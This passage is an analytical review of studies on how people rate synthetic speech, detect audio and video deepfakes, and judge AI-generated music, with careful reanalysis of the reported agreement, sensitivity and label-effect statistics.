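The dubbing test included official dubs, which averaged 4.97 overall, and a translation system that averaged 1.42. Almost anyone can rank those two correctly. The Persian clips all came from one system, as did the dialogues in Meta's main data set, so those raters had much smaller differences to find. Comparing agreement across these studies therefore doesn't show that lip synchronisation is easier to judge than naturalness. It is safer to compare scores within the dubbing test, because the same people saw the same clips. They agreed less about lips and timing than about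 overall quality. Koudounas and colleagues conclude that people find fine timing hard to score consistently, which is plausible, although the clips may also have differed less in timing than in overall quality.

*SpeechJudge* compares how often raters agree when choosing between two options in speech, images and text. The rate was 69.0% for its own speech data, 65.3% for ImageReward, a data set of preferences between generated images, and 72.6% for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's preferences between written answers. The text figure dates from 2022, and language models have since improved so much that it may not hold for today's answers. All three figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing and well below full agreement. The small gaps between them don't establish that text is easier to judge than speech or images, because agreement depends heavily on how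 different the paired outputs are.

### Noise or taste

The formulas above treat disagreement as error, which a larger panel averages away. But if listeners disagree because they like different things or hear differently, a larger panel only gives a more precise average of their preferences.

Two listeners might agree on 69% of pairs either because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. If one clip in every pair really is more natural and each listener picks it 81% of the time, two listeners agree on 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, of the pairs, and a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Two listeners also agree on 69% of the pairs if everybody agrees about 38% of them and taste divides listeners evenly over the other 62%. But on the divided pairs, the majority among three listeners depends on which three were asked, and even a thousand listeners would split about 500 to 500.

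Testers could distinguish these cases by asking the same people about the same pairs some weeks later. Listeners who make random errors would contradict themselves on about 31% of the pairs, as often as they contradict each other, while listeners with settled tastes would repeat their answers. Larger panels would also show whether most pairs divide people about 80–20 or whether some pairs are unanimous and others evenly split. Two or three judgments per pair are too few to tell.

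The Persian results partly support averaging. The seven-rater averages for naturalness were reliable enough to suggest that listeners shared some idea of which clips sounded natural. But an average can be reliable even when a minority consistently prefers different clips. The 11 women on the panel gave lower average ratings than the 11 men, by 0.30 points for naturalness, 0.48 for similarity and 0.42 for intelligibility. With groups this small, a few strict raters could account for the gap. It could also arise if women were equally stricter about every clip, in which case they would rank the clips the same way as men. A difference in taste would mean that men and women ranked the clips differently, which each group's average scores can't reveal.

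Among the *SpeechJudge* pairs without ties, annotators agreed on 74.4% of those in ordinary Chinese speech but only 61.7% of those in ordinary English speech. The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators, who were mostly native Mandarin speakers and judged English as a second language. However, when ties still counted as an answer, agreement was almost the same, at 55.5% for Chinese and 54.9% for English. Annotators apparently disagreed more often about whether there was any difference between the Chinese clips, and more often about which of the English clips was better. Unfamiliarity with English could cause that, but so could English clips with different faults that people weigh differently. Native English speakers would have to judge the same pairs to show which explanation is right, and the researchers plan to recruit some. Until then, they say, the data mainly reflect the preferences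 of Chinese and Chinese–English bilingual listeners. Hiring more annotators from the same company would measure those preferences more precisely, but the sample would be no more representative.

Differences in hearing can divide a panel in the same way. If a younger listener gives a hissing clip a 2 and an older one who can't hear the hiss gives it a 5, the average of 3.5 matches neither person's experience. A clip that everyone finds mediocre could also average 3.5.

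Common ways of cleaning data remove the evidence of such splits. A majority vote gives a 2–1 decision the same label as a unanimous one. Shen and colleagues average the ratings of each dialogue and round the result to a whole number before training their predictor on it. Yu and colleagues send ratings for review if they differ by more than one point, although they calculate alpha from the original scores. These rules make sense for factual questions, where a dissenter is usually mistaken. For questions of taste, it is better to keep each person's ratings along with their language, age and any hearing loss, so that later users of the data can check whether disagreement is related to any of these.

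## Telling synthetic speech from recorded speech

Whether a voice is synthetic is a question of fact, so researchers can count listeners' errors as well as their disagreements. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest count so far, from an online game. A player hears one clip, can replay it as often as they like, and labels it real or fake. The player then sees the right answer and the label from a *detector*, a program that classifies the same clip.

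The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC publishes the data on its page *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, which dates the judgments to 2025 and 2026. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) used the same game with earlier voices. The last two rows of the table give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published percentages.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
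|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthetic speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes that players called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips that players called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 points. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have grown sceptical of all recordings.

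### Scepticism or harder clips

The players of 2026 were worse than those of 2021 at telling their real clips from their fake ones, although their score on fakes held steady. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as wrongly flagging more real clips. With the 2021 sensitivity of 1.21, players who wrongly flagged 35.9% of real clips would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but the 2026 players caught 71.2%.

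The drop on real speech has two parts. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.92 and players had leaned neither way, they would have been right about 68% of the time on both kinds of clip. That accounts for about five of the 8.6 points. The other 3.6 come from the new leaning towards "fake", which also explains why accuracy on fakes held up so well. (These calculations assume that impressions of real and fake clips vary equally, which may not be true of a mix of 138 systems.)

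Sensitivity depends on the clips as much as on the listener, and newer systems probably leave fewer flaws to hear, so lower sensitivity doesn't mean that people's hearing got worse. Müller and Choong may be right that people still notice a metallic syllable as readily as they did in 2021, but the percentages can't establish this. They support only a small increase in scepticism.

### What else changed between the two games

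Even that small increase may have causes other than a change in public attitudes. The real clips in the 2021 game all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection that researchers built to test detectors. The real clips in the later game came from three other collections. One of them, LJSpeech, consists of one woman reading non-fiction books aloud.

How often listeners mistake real speech for fake depends heavily on which real recordings they hear. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,212 Americans on three collections of real and computer-generated clips and took a majority vote among three listeners for each clip. The votes wrongly labelled 3% of real clips as computer-generated in one collection, 15% in another and 23% in a third, whose real clips came from LJSpeech. Some of that spread reflects how convincing the fakes in each collection were. Still,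 listeners also did badly with LJSpeech in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), which was done several years before the recent game and used a single, now dated, speech generator. Its participants heard either LJSpeech or a similar Mandarin collection and called 32% of the real clips fake, close to the 35.9% in the game. The game's public data identify the source of every real clip, so other researchers could check whether one collection caused most of the false alarms.

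The mix of real and fake clips may also have affected players' answers. Müller and Choong say each clip had an even chance of being real, but accuracies of 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on fakes average to their overall figure of 68.7% only if about 65% of the judgments were of fakes. Their separate results for newer and older types of system imply about the same share. Players saw the right answer after every round, so they could have learned that "fake" was the better guess when in doubt. A slight leaning towards "fake" would then be a sensible way to play the game and would not show how they treat recordings elsewhere.

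Software also chose which fakes to play, and it more often chose systems whose clips earlier players had often missed. Suppose a game contained two systems, and players caught 95% of clips from one and 55% from the other. With equal numbers of clips, the average would be 75%. Under the game's rule, the harder system would come up about six times as often, and the average would fall to 61%. Both games used this rule, but one had 13 systems and the other had 138, so the two figures for fakes are averages over differently weighted sets of clips.

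The players also differed in how much they played. They were volunteers who came across the game and chose how long to stay. Müller and colleagues left out anyone who played fewer than ten rounds, while the later study set the minimum at five. The average player contributed about 32 judgments in 2021 and 20 in 2026. Practice improves scores in this game, so the earlier players had an advantage.

### Which voices, and which players

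The 2026 results vary widely by type of system. For each type, this table shows the share of fakes that players caught and a sensitivity calculated with the same false-alarm rate of 35.9%.

| Type of system | Fakes caught | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that produce speech piece by piece | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older text-to-speech systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
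| Flow-matching systems, which turn noise into speech in steps | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Fakes from the ASVspoof 5 detection contest | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The voices that anyone can pay to use online are thus the hardest to detect, although players still did better than guessing. Müller has a commercial interest here because he also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and had voices in the test.

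Results for older systems offer some support for the view that listeners haven't lost their skill. In 2021, Tacotron 2 was among the hardest systems to spot, and players caught only about 50% to 60% of its clips. In 2026, players caught 75.4% of clips from the family of systems it belongs to. The higher false-alarm rate alone would have raised a 55% detection rate to only about 64%, so people may have learned to recognise the faults of that generation. But the 2026 figure covers many systems, and some may have been worse than the version of Tacotron 2 used in 2021.

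Practice with feedback improved players' accuracy, but only for about the first 20 rounds. Players in 2026 were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after round 15. Only 136 people were still playing at round 50, and those who stayed may have been better from the start. Müller and colleagues partly avoided that problem by following only players who completed at least 20 rounds. These players improved from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, then stopped improving.

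Differences between players were small and inconsistent. In 2021, native English speakers did slightly better than others, accuracy declined with age, and knowledge of computing made no difference. In 2026, age and native language hardly mattered, while people who rated themselves experts in computing scored about four points higher than the rest. Few older people played, so the game provides little evidence about the retired people whom telephone fraudsters often call.

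The detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026, which Müller and Choong call stable compared with the 95.5% they give for 2021. But the detector that reached about 95% in the earlier study had learned a shortcut, because real clips in that collection tended to contain more silence. After Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from the ends of the clips, a different detector had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the players. The researchers used their own detector in 2026 and trained it partly on internal data, so its score doesn't independently measure how well detectors handle new voices.

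### Marking the fake parts of a recording

A forger may replace only a few words in a genuine recording. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked 47 native English speakers to mark whatever sounded artificial in 20 clips, each longer than ten seconds. Five clips were real, five were entirely synthetic, and ten were real speech with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. Listeners could mark a whole stretch or flag a single moment. The researchers divided every clip into 0.2-second windows and counted how many each listener labelled correctly, with a small allowance for reaction time.

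| Speech | Windows marked as fake | Windows scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Synthetic passages in mixed clips | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Real passages in mixed clips | 11.4% | 88.6% |

Whether the 8.3% is below chance, as Erscoi and Kinnunen describe it, depends on the scoring. Chance is 50% when a listener has to call a whole clip real or fake. In this study, a listener who marked nothing would score 100% on real clips and zero on fully synthetic ones, however good their hearing. A listener who recognised a ten-second clip as fake and put one flag at the oddest moment would score about 5%.

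The 8.3% is more informative when compared with the 3.6% of windows that listeners marked in real clips. Those rates give a *d′* of 0.41 and a *c* of 1.59, which means that listeners were slightly able to tell synthetic speech from real speech and very reluctant to mark anything. Erscoi and Kinnunen's own estimate of the group's sensitivity is similar, at 0.43.

Their majority verdicts have the same problem. A clip counted as real if it ended up with no marks, as partly synthetic if marks covered up to 70% of it, and as fully synthetic above that. None of the five fully synthetic clips reached 70%, so the group scored zero out of five. But all five were classed as partly synthetic, compared with at most one of the five real clips. If the question had been whether a clip contained any fake speech, the group would have been right about all five. With so few clips, this is only weak evidence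 of what a crowd could do.

Listeners noticed synthetic passages more easily next to real speech, probably because they could compare the two. They marked only 29.3% of the synthetic windows in mixed clips, but this was more than three times the rate in fully synthetic clips. They also became more suspicious of the real passages in mixed clips, but their sensitivity still rose, to about 0.66.

The same people rated the fully synthetic clips lower for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity, by an average of 1.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that listeners sensed a difference without acting on it. Rating a general impression is also easier than finding where a fake begins and ends. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* provides other evidence of a gap between reaction and decision. Brief training changed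 listeners' brain responses to AI speech but didn't make them better at telling it from human speech.

Telling listeners where a clip came from had no reliable overall effect on their accuracy. Some listeners read that the voices came from a promising new technology, and others that they came from an attacker. On a random half of the trials, the clip was also labelled as coming "from a verified source". The instructions had already told everyone to look for fakes, though, so the label may have had less effect than it would on an unsuspecting person.

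Scoring also explains another result below chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 people, who were right 37.5% of the time. But listeners could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure" and the rest were random guesses, the expected score would be 37.5%. Their estimate of *d′*, about zero, is a fairer summary. It is based on only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, all reading the same scripts with the "uh"s and "um"s written in, which may well have made the human speakers sound artificial.

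### Language, speaking style and familiar voices

Listeners who know the language are better at telling real speech from synthetic speech than listeners who don't know it at all. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese, almost none of whom knew any of the other language. They heard 40 real clips from audiobooks and celebrity interviews, and 40 clones of the same speakers saying the same words. The researchers made at least three versions of each clone with ElevenLabs and kept the most convincing.

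Listeners were right 59.11% of the time overall, close to the 62% average for audio in a meta-analysis that Müller and Choong cite. However, language had a large effect on accuracy. This table gives sensitivities calculated from the average accuracy on real and synthetic clips.

| Listeners and material | Own language (*d′*) | Foreign language (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, interviews | 1.31 | 0.37 |
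| Spanish, audiobooks | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Japanese, interviews | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| Japanese, audiobooks | 0.77 | 0.08 |

Japanese listeners could not tell real Spanish from synthetic Spanish. San Segundo and colleagues report a more uneven effect, with significant differences in only some conditions. They tested accuracy on real and synthetic clips separately, so a group's bias towards one answer could hide or exaggerate its ability to hear a difference. Each figure in the table is based on only 20 clips, but listeners did better in their own language in all four rows.

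This is consistent with the 2026 game, in which native speakers had no significant advantage, since non-native speakers who choose to play a game in English probably understand it well. It is also consistent with Mai and colleagues' finding of no difference between English and Mandarin, since each of their groups was fluent in the language it heard.

The effect of speaking style is less clear. San Segundo and colleagues expected cloned interviews to be easier to detect than cloned audiobooks, since spontaneous speech is full of hesitations and broken-off words that a generator has to imitate. Spanish listeners did much better on Spanish interviews than on Spanish audiobooks, but Japanese listeners detected 65% of cloned audiobooks in their own language and only 49% of cloned interviews.

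Recognising the speaker made no significant difference either. However, San Segundo and colleagues relied on listeners to report whether they knew a celebrity's voice, and they cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy rose to about 80% for famous speakers. Cloning has improved since then. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical participant answered "same person" 83.3% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two similar speakers. When participants had to say whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). A familiar voice is therefore weak evidence of who is calling.

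Players of the 2026 game lean towards answering "fake", but most of San Segundo and colleagues' results lean towards "natural", as do the majority votes in all three of Warren and colleagues' collections. Both teams avoided the word "deepfake" and asked whether a voice was "artificial" or "computer generated", while the game asks players to spot fakes. This difference in wording may explain part of the difference in results. If so, neither leaning would be a good guide to how people respond to a voice on the phone when nobody has asked them to judge it.

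### Confidence

Listeners' confidence predicts their accuracy better in some studies than in others. In San Segundo and colleagues' study, the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high at the top level of confidence as at the baseline level for Spanish listeners, but less than twice as high for Japanese listeners. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, confidence averaged 71.5%, while the majority verdicts were right for 60% of clips. Bhatti and colleagues found that participants often gave wrong answers with moderate or high confidence, and about half were "very confident" about some of the synthetic clips that most participants took for human.

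These results are compatible because listeners can be more accurate when they feel sure and still be overconfident on average. A bank clerk's strong feeling that a voice is human therefore deserves somewhat more weight than a weak one, but neither is a sound basis for approving a payment.

Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) describes an online quiz in which people report their confidence before hearing any clips and again after judging all 15, but before seeing their score. Comparing the two reports could show whether doing the task makes people less confident. By July 2026 the university had recorded 1,681 responses with an average score of 10.48 out of 15 (69.8%), but it had published no results on confidence.

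People may misjudge their own ability because their scores could depend largely on luck. If everyone had exactly the same skill, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.8. The actual figure is 2.11, so luck could account for roughly 70% of the variance. Someone who gets 13 out of 15 therefore learns rather little about how good they are.

The quiz uses clips from ASVspoof 2019, as the 2021 game did. The quiz's average is only three points below the game's, which suggests that people still find those voices about as hard to judge. Separate figures for real and synthetic clips would be more useful, because they could show whether listeners now distrust the kind of recordings that the 2021 players heard.

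### The cues that listeners cite

When Warren and colleagues asked participants what had affected their decisions, 22% of the reasons concerned tone, pitch and rhythm, and 18% concerned accent, articulation or choice of words. About a third were general impressions, such as "robotic" or "natural". Spanish and Japanese listeners gave similar reasons in San Segundo and colleagues' study. The Spanish group most often mentioned intonation, pauses and speed, and the Japanese group mentioned inflection, intonation and fluency. Both groups often treated breathing as a sign of a real person.

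Some of these reasons rest on outdated beliefs about what computers can do. Several participants in Warren and colleagues' study assumed that a synthetic voice could not have a regional accent. Another wrote, "I don't think a computer can mimic a speech disorder." People also took background laughter or conversation as proof of a live recording, although a forger can add either to a synthetic voice in minutes. One participant who relied on accents began to doubt that rule partway through the test, after hearing an Irish voice.

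Warren and colleagues report that when a clip was fake, answers citing breathing or a "human-like" voice were more often wrong than right. This is weak evidence against those cues, because a listener who gives "it sounds human" as a reason has nearly always answered "human", which is wrong for any fake. To find out whether breathing is a useful cue, researchers need to compare how often it occurs in real and fake clips.

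Reasons that could support either answer are a better test of listeners' judgment. In Warren and colleagues' data, people who mentioned hesitations, speed or recording quality were usually right about both real and fake clips, but all the fakes came from collections published in 2021 or earlier. Mai and colleagues found that listeners cited pauses, tone and intonation just as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. In Bhatti and colleagues' more recent test, the scripts included the same hesitations for human and synthetic voices, and listeners still took them as signs of a person.

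Small details of pronunciation may be more useful cues, but the evidence is weak. Spanish listeners mentioned particular consonants, such as an overemphasised "s", 13 times and were right 11 times. However, only five people gave such reasons, and listeners with the Spanish group's usual accuracy on interviews would do as well on 13 clips about one time in eight. All six comments about regional accent were correct. One listener knew that the real speaker used Andalusian Spanish and noticed that the clone spoke Castilian. Such a mismatch is good evidence, but listeners can notice it only if they know how the person really talks.

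Programs can still detect some differences between synthetic and recorded speech that people struggle to use. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) notes that many irregularities in timing and articulation have become fainter as synthesis has improved, but remain useful for forensic analysis and automatic detection. Research cited in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared hand-labelled cues, including breaths and unnatural pauses, and found that oddities of pitch and audio quality mattered most. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that detectors, too, use natural breathing as a strong sign of real speech and can misclassify fakes with convincing breaths.

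Breathing and hesitation can't help listeners recognise a human voice if someone has edited them out. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real and synthetic, and used only fluent sentences. They found that voice clones could sound as real as the human recordings. An advertiser or podcaster might clean up a genuine recording in the same way, so the absence of breathing is poor evidence that a voice is fake.

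The cues that listeners trust most as signs of a person, such as breaths, hesitations, accents and background noise, therefore no longer reliably distinguish current synthetic voices from real ones. A metallic syllable or garbled word in an otherwise clean recording is still a good reason for suspicion, and such faults may be why players still catch more than half of the commercial fakes. But a bad phone line can produce similar sounds in a real voice, and many of the best synthetic clips have no audible faults.

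## Judging AI-generated music

Listeners have a weaker standard for judging music than for judging voices, which they can compare with a lifetime of hearing people talk. Musicians have used synthesisers, drum machines and pitch correction for decades, so an artificial sound doesn't prove that a machine wrote the song. Listeners' ratings of a song's quality may also depend on who they think made it.

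### Random pairs and matched pairs

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli et al., 2025) tested whether people could pick out the AI song in a pair. Users of the music generator Suno had posted the AI songs on Reddit. The human songs came from a 2019 collection by independent artists, which predates Suno. Each participant judged five pairs. Two were random pairs drawn from five AI songs and five human songs in different genres. Two came from a set of ten matched pairs, in which the songs shared a genre and audio-analysis software rated them as very similar. The fifth, an attention check, paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song whose lyrics state that it is not human.

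The researchers analysed answers from 308 of the 653 people who logged in. The rest stopped early, failed the Beethoven check or already knew one of the other songs. When listeners named one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time for matched pairs, and 75% for matched pairs with lyrics.

Those percentages exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell". Each pair contained exactly one AI song, and if those answers count as errors, listeners got only 34% of the pairs right.

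Matching can help because songs in different genres differ in many ways that have nothing to do with who made them. A listener who thinks electronic music sounds artificial may suspect a human dance track more than an AI rock ballad. With two rock ballads, that prejudice applies equally to both, and an oddity in the singing stands out. The earlier formula for paired choices assumed that a judge's impressions of the two items vary independently. If the impressions have a correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes

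expected share correct = Φ(*d′* / √(2(1 − *ρ*)))

so accuracy rises with *ρ* even if the listener's sensitivity stays the same. For this effect alone to raise accuracy from 53% to 66%, the correlation would have to be about 0.97, which seems too high. But the 53% has a margin of error of about five points, and starting from 58% would require only 0.76.

Some of the gap may exist because the AI songs in the matched pairs had more obvious flaws. Figueiredo and colleagues call the effect of matching causal, but they used different songs in the matched and random pairs. When their statistical model allowed some pairs to be harder than others, the effect had a *p*-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Matching probably helps, but a better test would pair each AI song with both a similar human song and a random one.

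A reviewer who hears only one song has nothing to compare it with. The 53% implies a *d′* of about 0.1, and an unbiased reviewer with that sensitivity would be right about 52% of the time on single songs. Hearing some human songs in the same style first might help the reviewer.

Developers of detection programs match songs for a different reason. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) matched songs in *MUSEBENCH*, a collection of 361,166 tracks, to stop programs from relying on differences in genre, tempo or production quality. Matching should make detection harder for programs that could exploit those differences, but easier for listeners who would be misled by them.

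### How a survey arrived at 97%

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer (2025). In the survey, 9,000 adults in eight countries listened to two AI songs and one real song, and Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference. Deezer promotes its own software for detecting AI music, so it has an interest in the result.

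In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, O'Brien explains that participants failed unless they labelled all three tracks correctly. The 97% is therefore the share of participants who failed, not the share of wrong answers. Someone who is right about 80% of tracks would fail such a test about half the time.

However, only 3% of participants passed, whereas one in eight (12.5%) would have passed by flipping a coin for each track. Many of them probably had the same mistaken idea about at least one track. O'Brien played the same songs to ten people, who got 43% of the individual answers right. Several said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered "real".

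According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Asking 9,000 people measures reactions to those three tracks precisely but reveals little about other music. Press reports have also misdescribed the task. The Independent wrote that 97% had failed to pick the human song, though someone guessing would pick it one time in three. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* repeated in 2026 that only 3% of listeners could tell AI music from human music.

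A smaller experiment showed even more clearly that listeners can share a wrong idea of which music is AI-generated. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) played listeners two pairs of one-minute instrumentals, one calm and one upbeat, each with a track from Suno and a track by a human producer. About a third of the listeners saw no labels and had to say which track was which. They were right 56.9% of the time for the upbeat pair but only 13.7% for the calm pair, where four in five labelled the human track as AI. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so most of them could evidently hear a difference between the calm tracks.

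### Whether musicians do better

In Figueiredo and colleagues' study, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who had played for less than a year. People who knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't, and older listeners did worse. Comments about the singing, the sound or the production tended to accompany correct answers.

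Musicians have done poorly in other tests. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 music students whether each of 18 melodies came from a human, an AI system or a collaboration between the two. The students attributed 45.3% of the human melodies to a human, but also 32.4% of the AI melodies, which gives a *d′* of about 0.34. The AI melodies were single lines of notes from a small model trained on one composer's songs. They had no singing or studio production, which were among the most useful cues in Figueiredo and colleagues' study. The result is therefore a poor guide to how musicians would judge a full song from a commercial generator.

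*Echoes of Humanity* also leaves open how well experts judge composition, and the other evidence is limited. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) tested 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education on a piece by Beethoven and an AI imitation. Nine thought the Beethoven was the human piece, nine chose the imitation, and two were unsure. The monograph concludes that even experts can't tell the two apart. But the test used only one pair of pieces, and with 18 definite answers, the true share of experts who would choose correctly could be anywhere from about 26% to 74%.

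Listeners who know a genre well may notice faults that others miss. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) cites research in which Irish folk musicians recognised AI tunes by their excessive repetition and rigid structure. A listener who doesn't know the tradition might think both were part of the style.

### Liking a track and feeling its effect

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also asked their 152 listeners which track in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood. They had registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Listeners judged the human track more effective at conveying the mood in 58.9% of answers and the AI track in 33.9%. However, they preferred the AI track in 51.2% of answers and the human track in 43.1%.

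Those averages combine two pairs with different results. The AI track received 60.5% of preferences in the calm pair but 42.1% in the upbeat pair. The experiment used only two tracks from each source, so it can't show that people generally prefer AI music or that human music generally works better. The human tracks came from Myndstream, a wellness music company that employs Ray Chaudhuri.

Comparing preference with effectiveness is more informative, because the same people answered both questions about the same tracks. Their two answers matched about 71% of the time, compared with about 43% expected by chance (kappa is roughly 0.49), so people can prefer one track and still think another is more effective. Among answers that preferred the human track, 89% also rated it more effective, while 54.8% of answers that preferred the AI track rated that track more effective.

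*A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* also found that human music conveyed strong emotions better than AI music. Listeners correctly identified rage in 78.4% of cases for human music and 53.0% for AI music. The gap was much smaller for grief (92.2% and 88.0%). Recognising an emotion in a piece doesn't show that the listener felt it.

### What happens when the labels are swapped

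Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri gave some listeners correct labels and others reversed ones, so that the AI tracks appeared to be human.

| Labels | Preferred the AI track, calm | Preferred the AI track, upbeat | Found the human tracks more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 37% | 61% |
| Reversed | 72% | 50% | 53% |
| None | 69% | 39% | 63% |

People were more likely to prefer the AI tracks when they were labeled as human-made. The labels had no significant effect on which track seemed more effective, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers told the group with reversed labels about the swap, 17 people said their judgments had changed and 29 said they had not.

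Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, tested label effects with more listeners and more pieces. They played 300 people eight short piano pieces, four by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and four AI pieces modelled on them. Each piece was labelled "Human" or "AI", and the label was true half the time. People imagined a story during 57% of the pieces labelled "Human" and 50% of those labelled "AI". Their engagement with those stories averaged 3.42 and 3.23 on a six-point scale. The "AI" label lowered both measures whether or not it was true, while the actual composer made no clear difference.

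Other experiments have found no effect. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) told 400 people that songs were by either a human musician or an AI model, and the two groups gave similar ratings. But each person read about only one kind of creator, so the comparison was between different people. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations with reasonable confidence, but the effect on engagement in Wu and Holmes's experiment was only about 0.17, so the two results are compatible.

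The wording of a label also matters. Stammer and colleagues played AI tracks to 178 people in three groups. Average liking on a five-point scale was 2.88 in the group told that the music was by AI, 3.18 in the group told that it came from film soundtracks, and 2.87 in the group told that it was a mixture of human and AI music. The "soundtrack" label apparently raised ratings, but this may be because it suggested a professional film score, not just a human composer.

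After Stammer and colleagues accounted for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the advantage of the soundtrack label shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes explain most of the effect. But the margin of error runs from −0.02 to 0.43, so the original difference could still be real. They also measured attitudes after the listening test, when the label might already have influenced those attitudes.

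Genre may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 experiments and found that AI labels had a negative effect in some, no effect in others, and occasionally a positive one. In one set of experiments, an AI label lowered liking for classical music but had little effect on electronic music, perhaps because people already associate electronic music with machines. In another, 64 people reported more positive emotion from pop songs with an AI label.

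Listeners also guess whether music is AI-generated when nobody labels it. In Chang and Jing's study, students gave higher ratings to melodies they thought were human-made, even among the AI melodies. This could be bias, or the students may have assumed that the better melodies were human-made. The correlation between ratings and guesses can't distinguish these explanations, but experiments that assign labels at random can.

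### How stable the ratings are

Large differences between generators seem to show in ratings despite these influences. Stammer and colleagues' listeners rated tracks from Suno 0.59 points higher than tracks from another generator, Stable Audio, about twice the effect of the soundtrack label. Smaller differences could be less stable. People with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.37), and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that listeners' opinions of AI music are getting worse. If attitudes influence ratings, the same track could score lower a year later. He and Sun note that most experiments measure a single hearing of a short excerpt, so it is unclear whether people would still like the music after repeated listening.

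How much listeners disagree also depends on the question. Among listeners who saw no labels in Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, percentage agreement was at most 52% on which upbeat track they preferred and at least 60% on which was more effective. This is only one pair of tracks, but it fits the idea that people agree more about what sounds energetic than about what music they like.

### What a vote can teach a music model

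A vote for one song over another records which one a particular listener preferred at the time. Many such votes can teach a model what an audience tends to like, especially if the songs in each pair answer the same prompt. If one is jazz and the other is metal, the vote may reflect only the listener's favourite genre. A vote also doesn't show whether either song is good, because a listener can prefer one of two dull songs.

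A preference also doesn't show that the music serves its purpose. Of the 20 people who preferred the upbeat AI track without seeing labels, 13 thought the human track was more effective. A developer who used their votes to train a generator of energising music would reward the track that most of them thought was less effective. Asking listeners directly which track is more energising would be better.

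Asking more questions doesn't necessarily provide more information. Chang and Jing asked listeners eight questions about liking, beauty, quality and emotional expression, but a single general impression accounted for about 80% of the variation in the answers. Developers who want to know whether a song has a weak melody or a badly recorded voice need to ask about those faults specifically, and to ask listeners who can hear them.

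## Telling generated images and video from real ones

As of 2026, viewers can still tell generated video from real footage to some extent, but they miss many fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested viewers on clips of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. To make the fakes, they had an AI model describe 271 real clips and gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions of 30 clips each. The clips were silent and five seconds long, and viewers could replay each one up to ten times. The researchers did not tell viewers that half the clips were fake.

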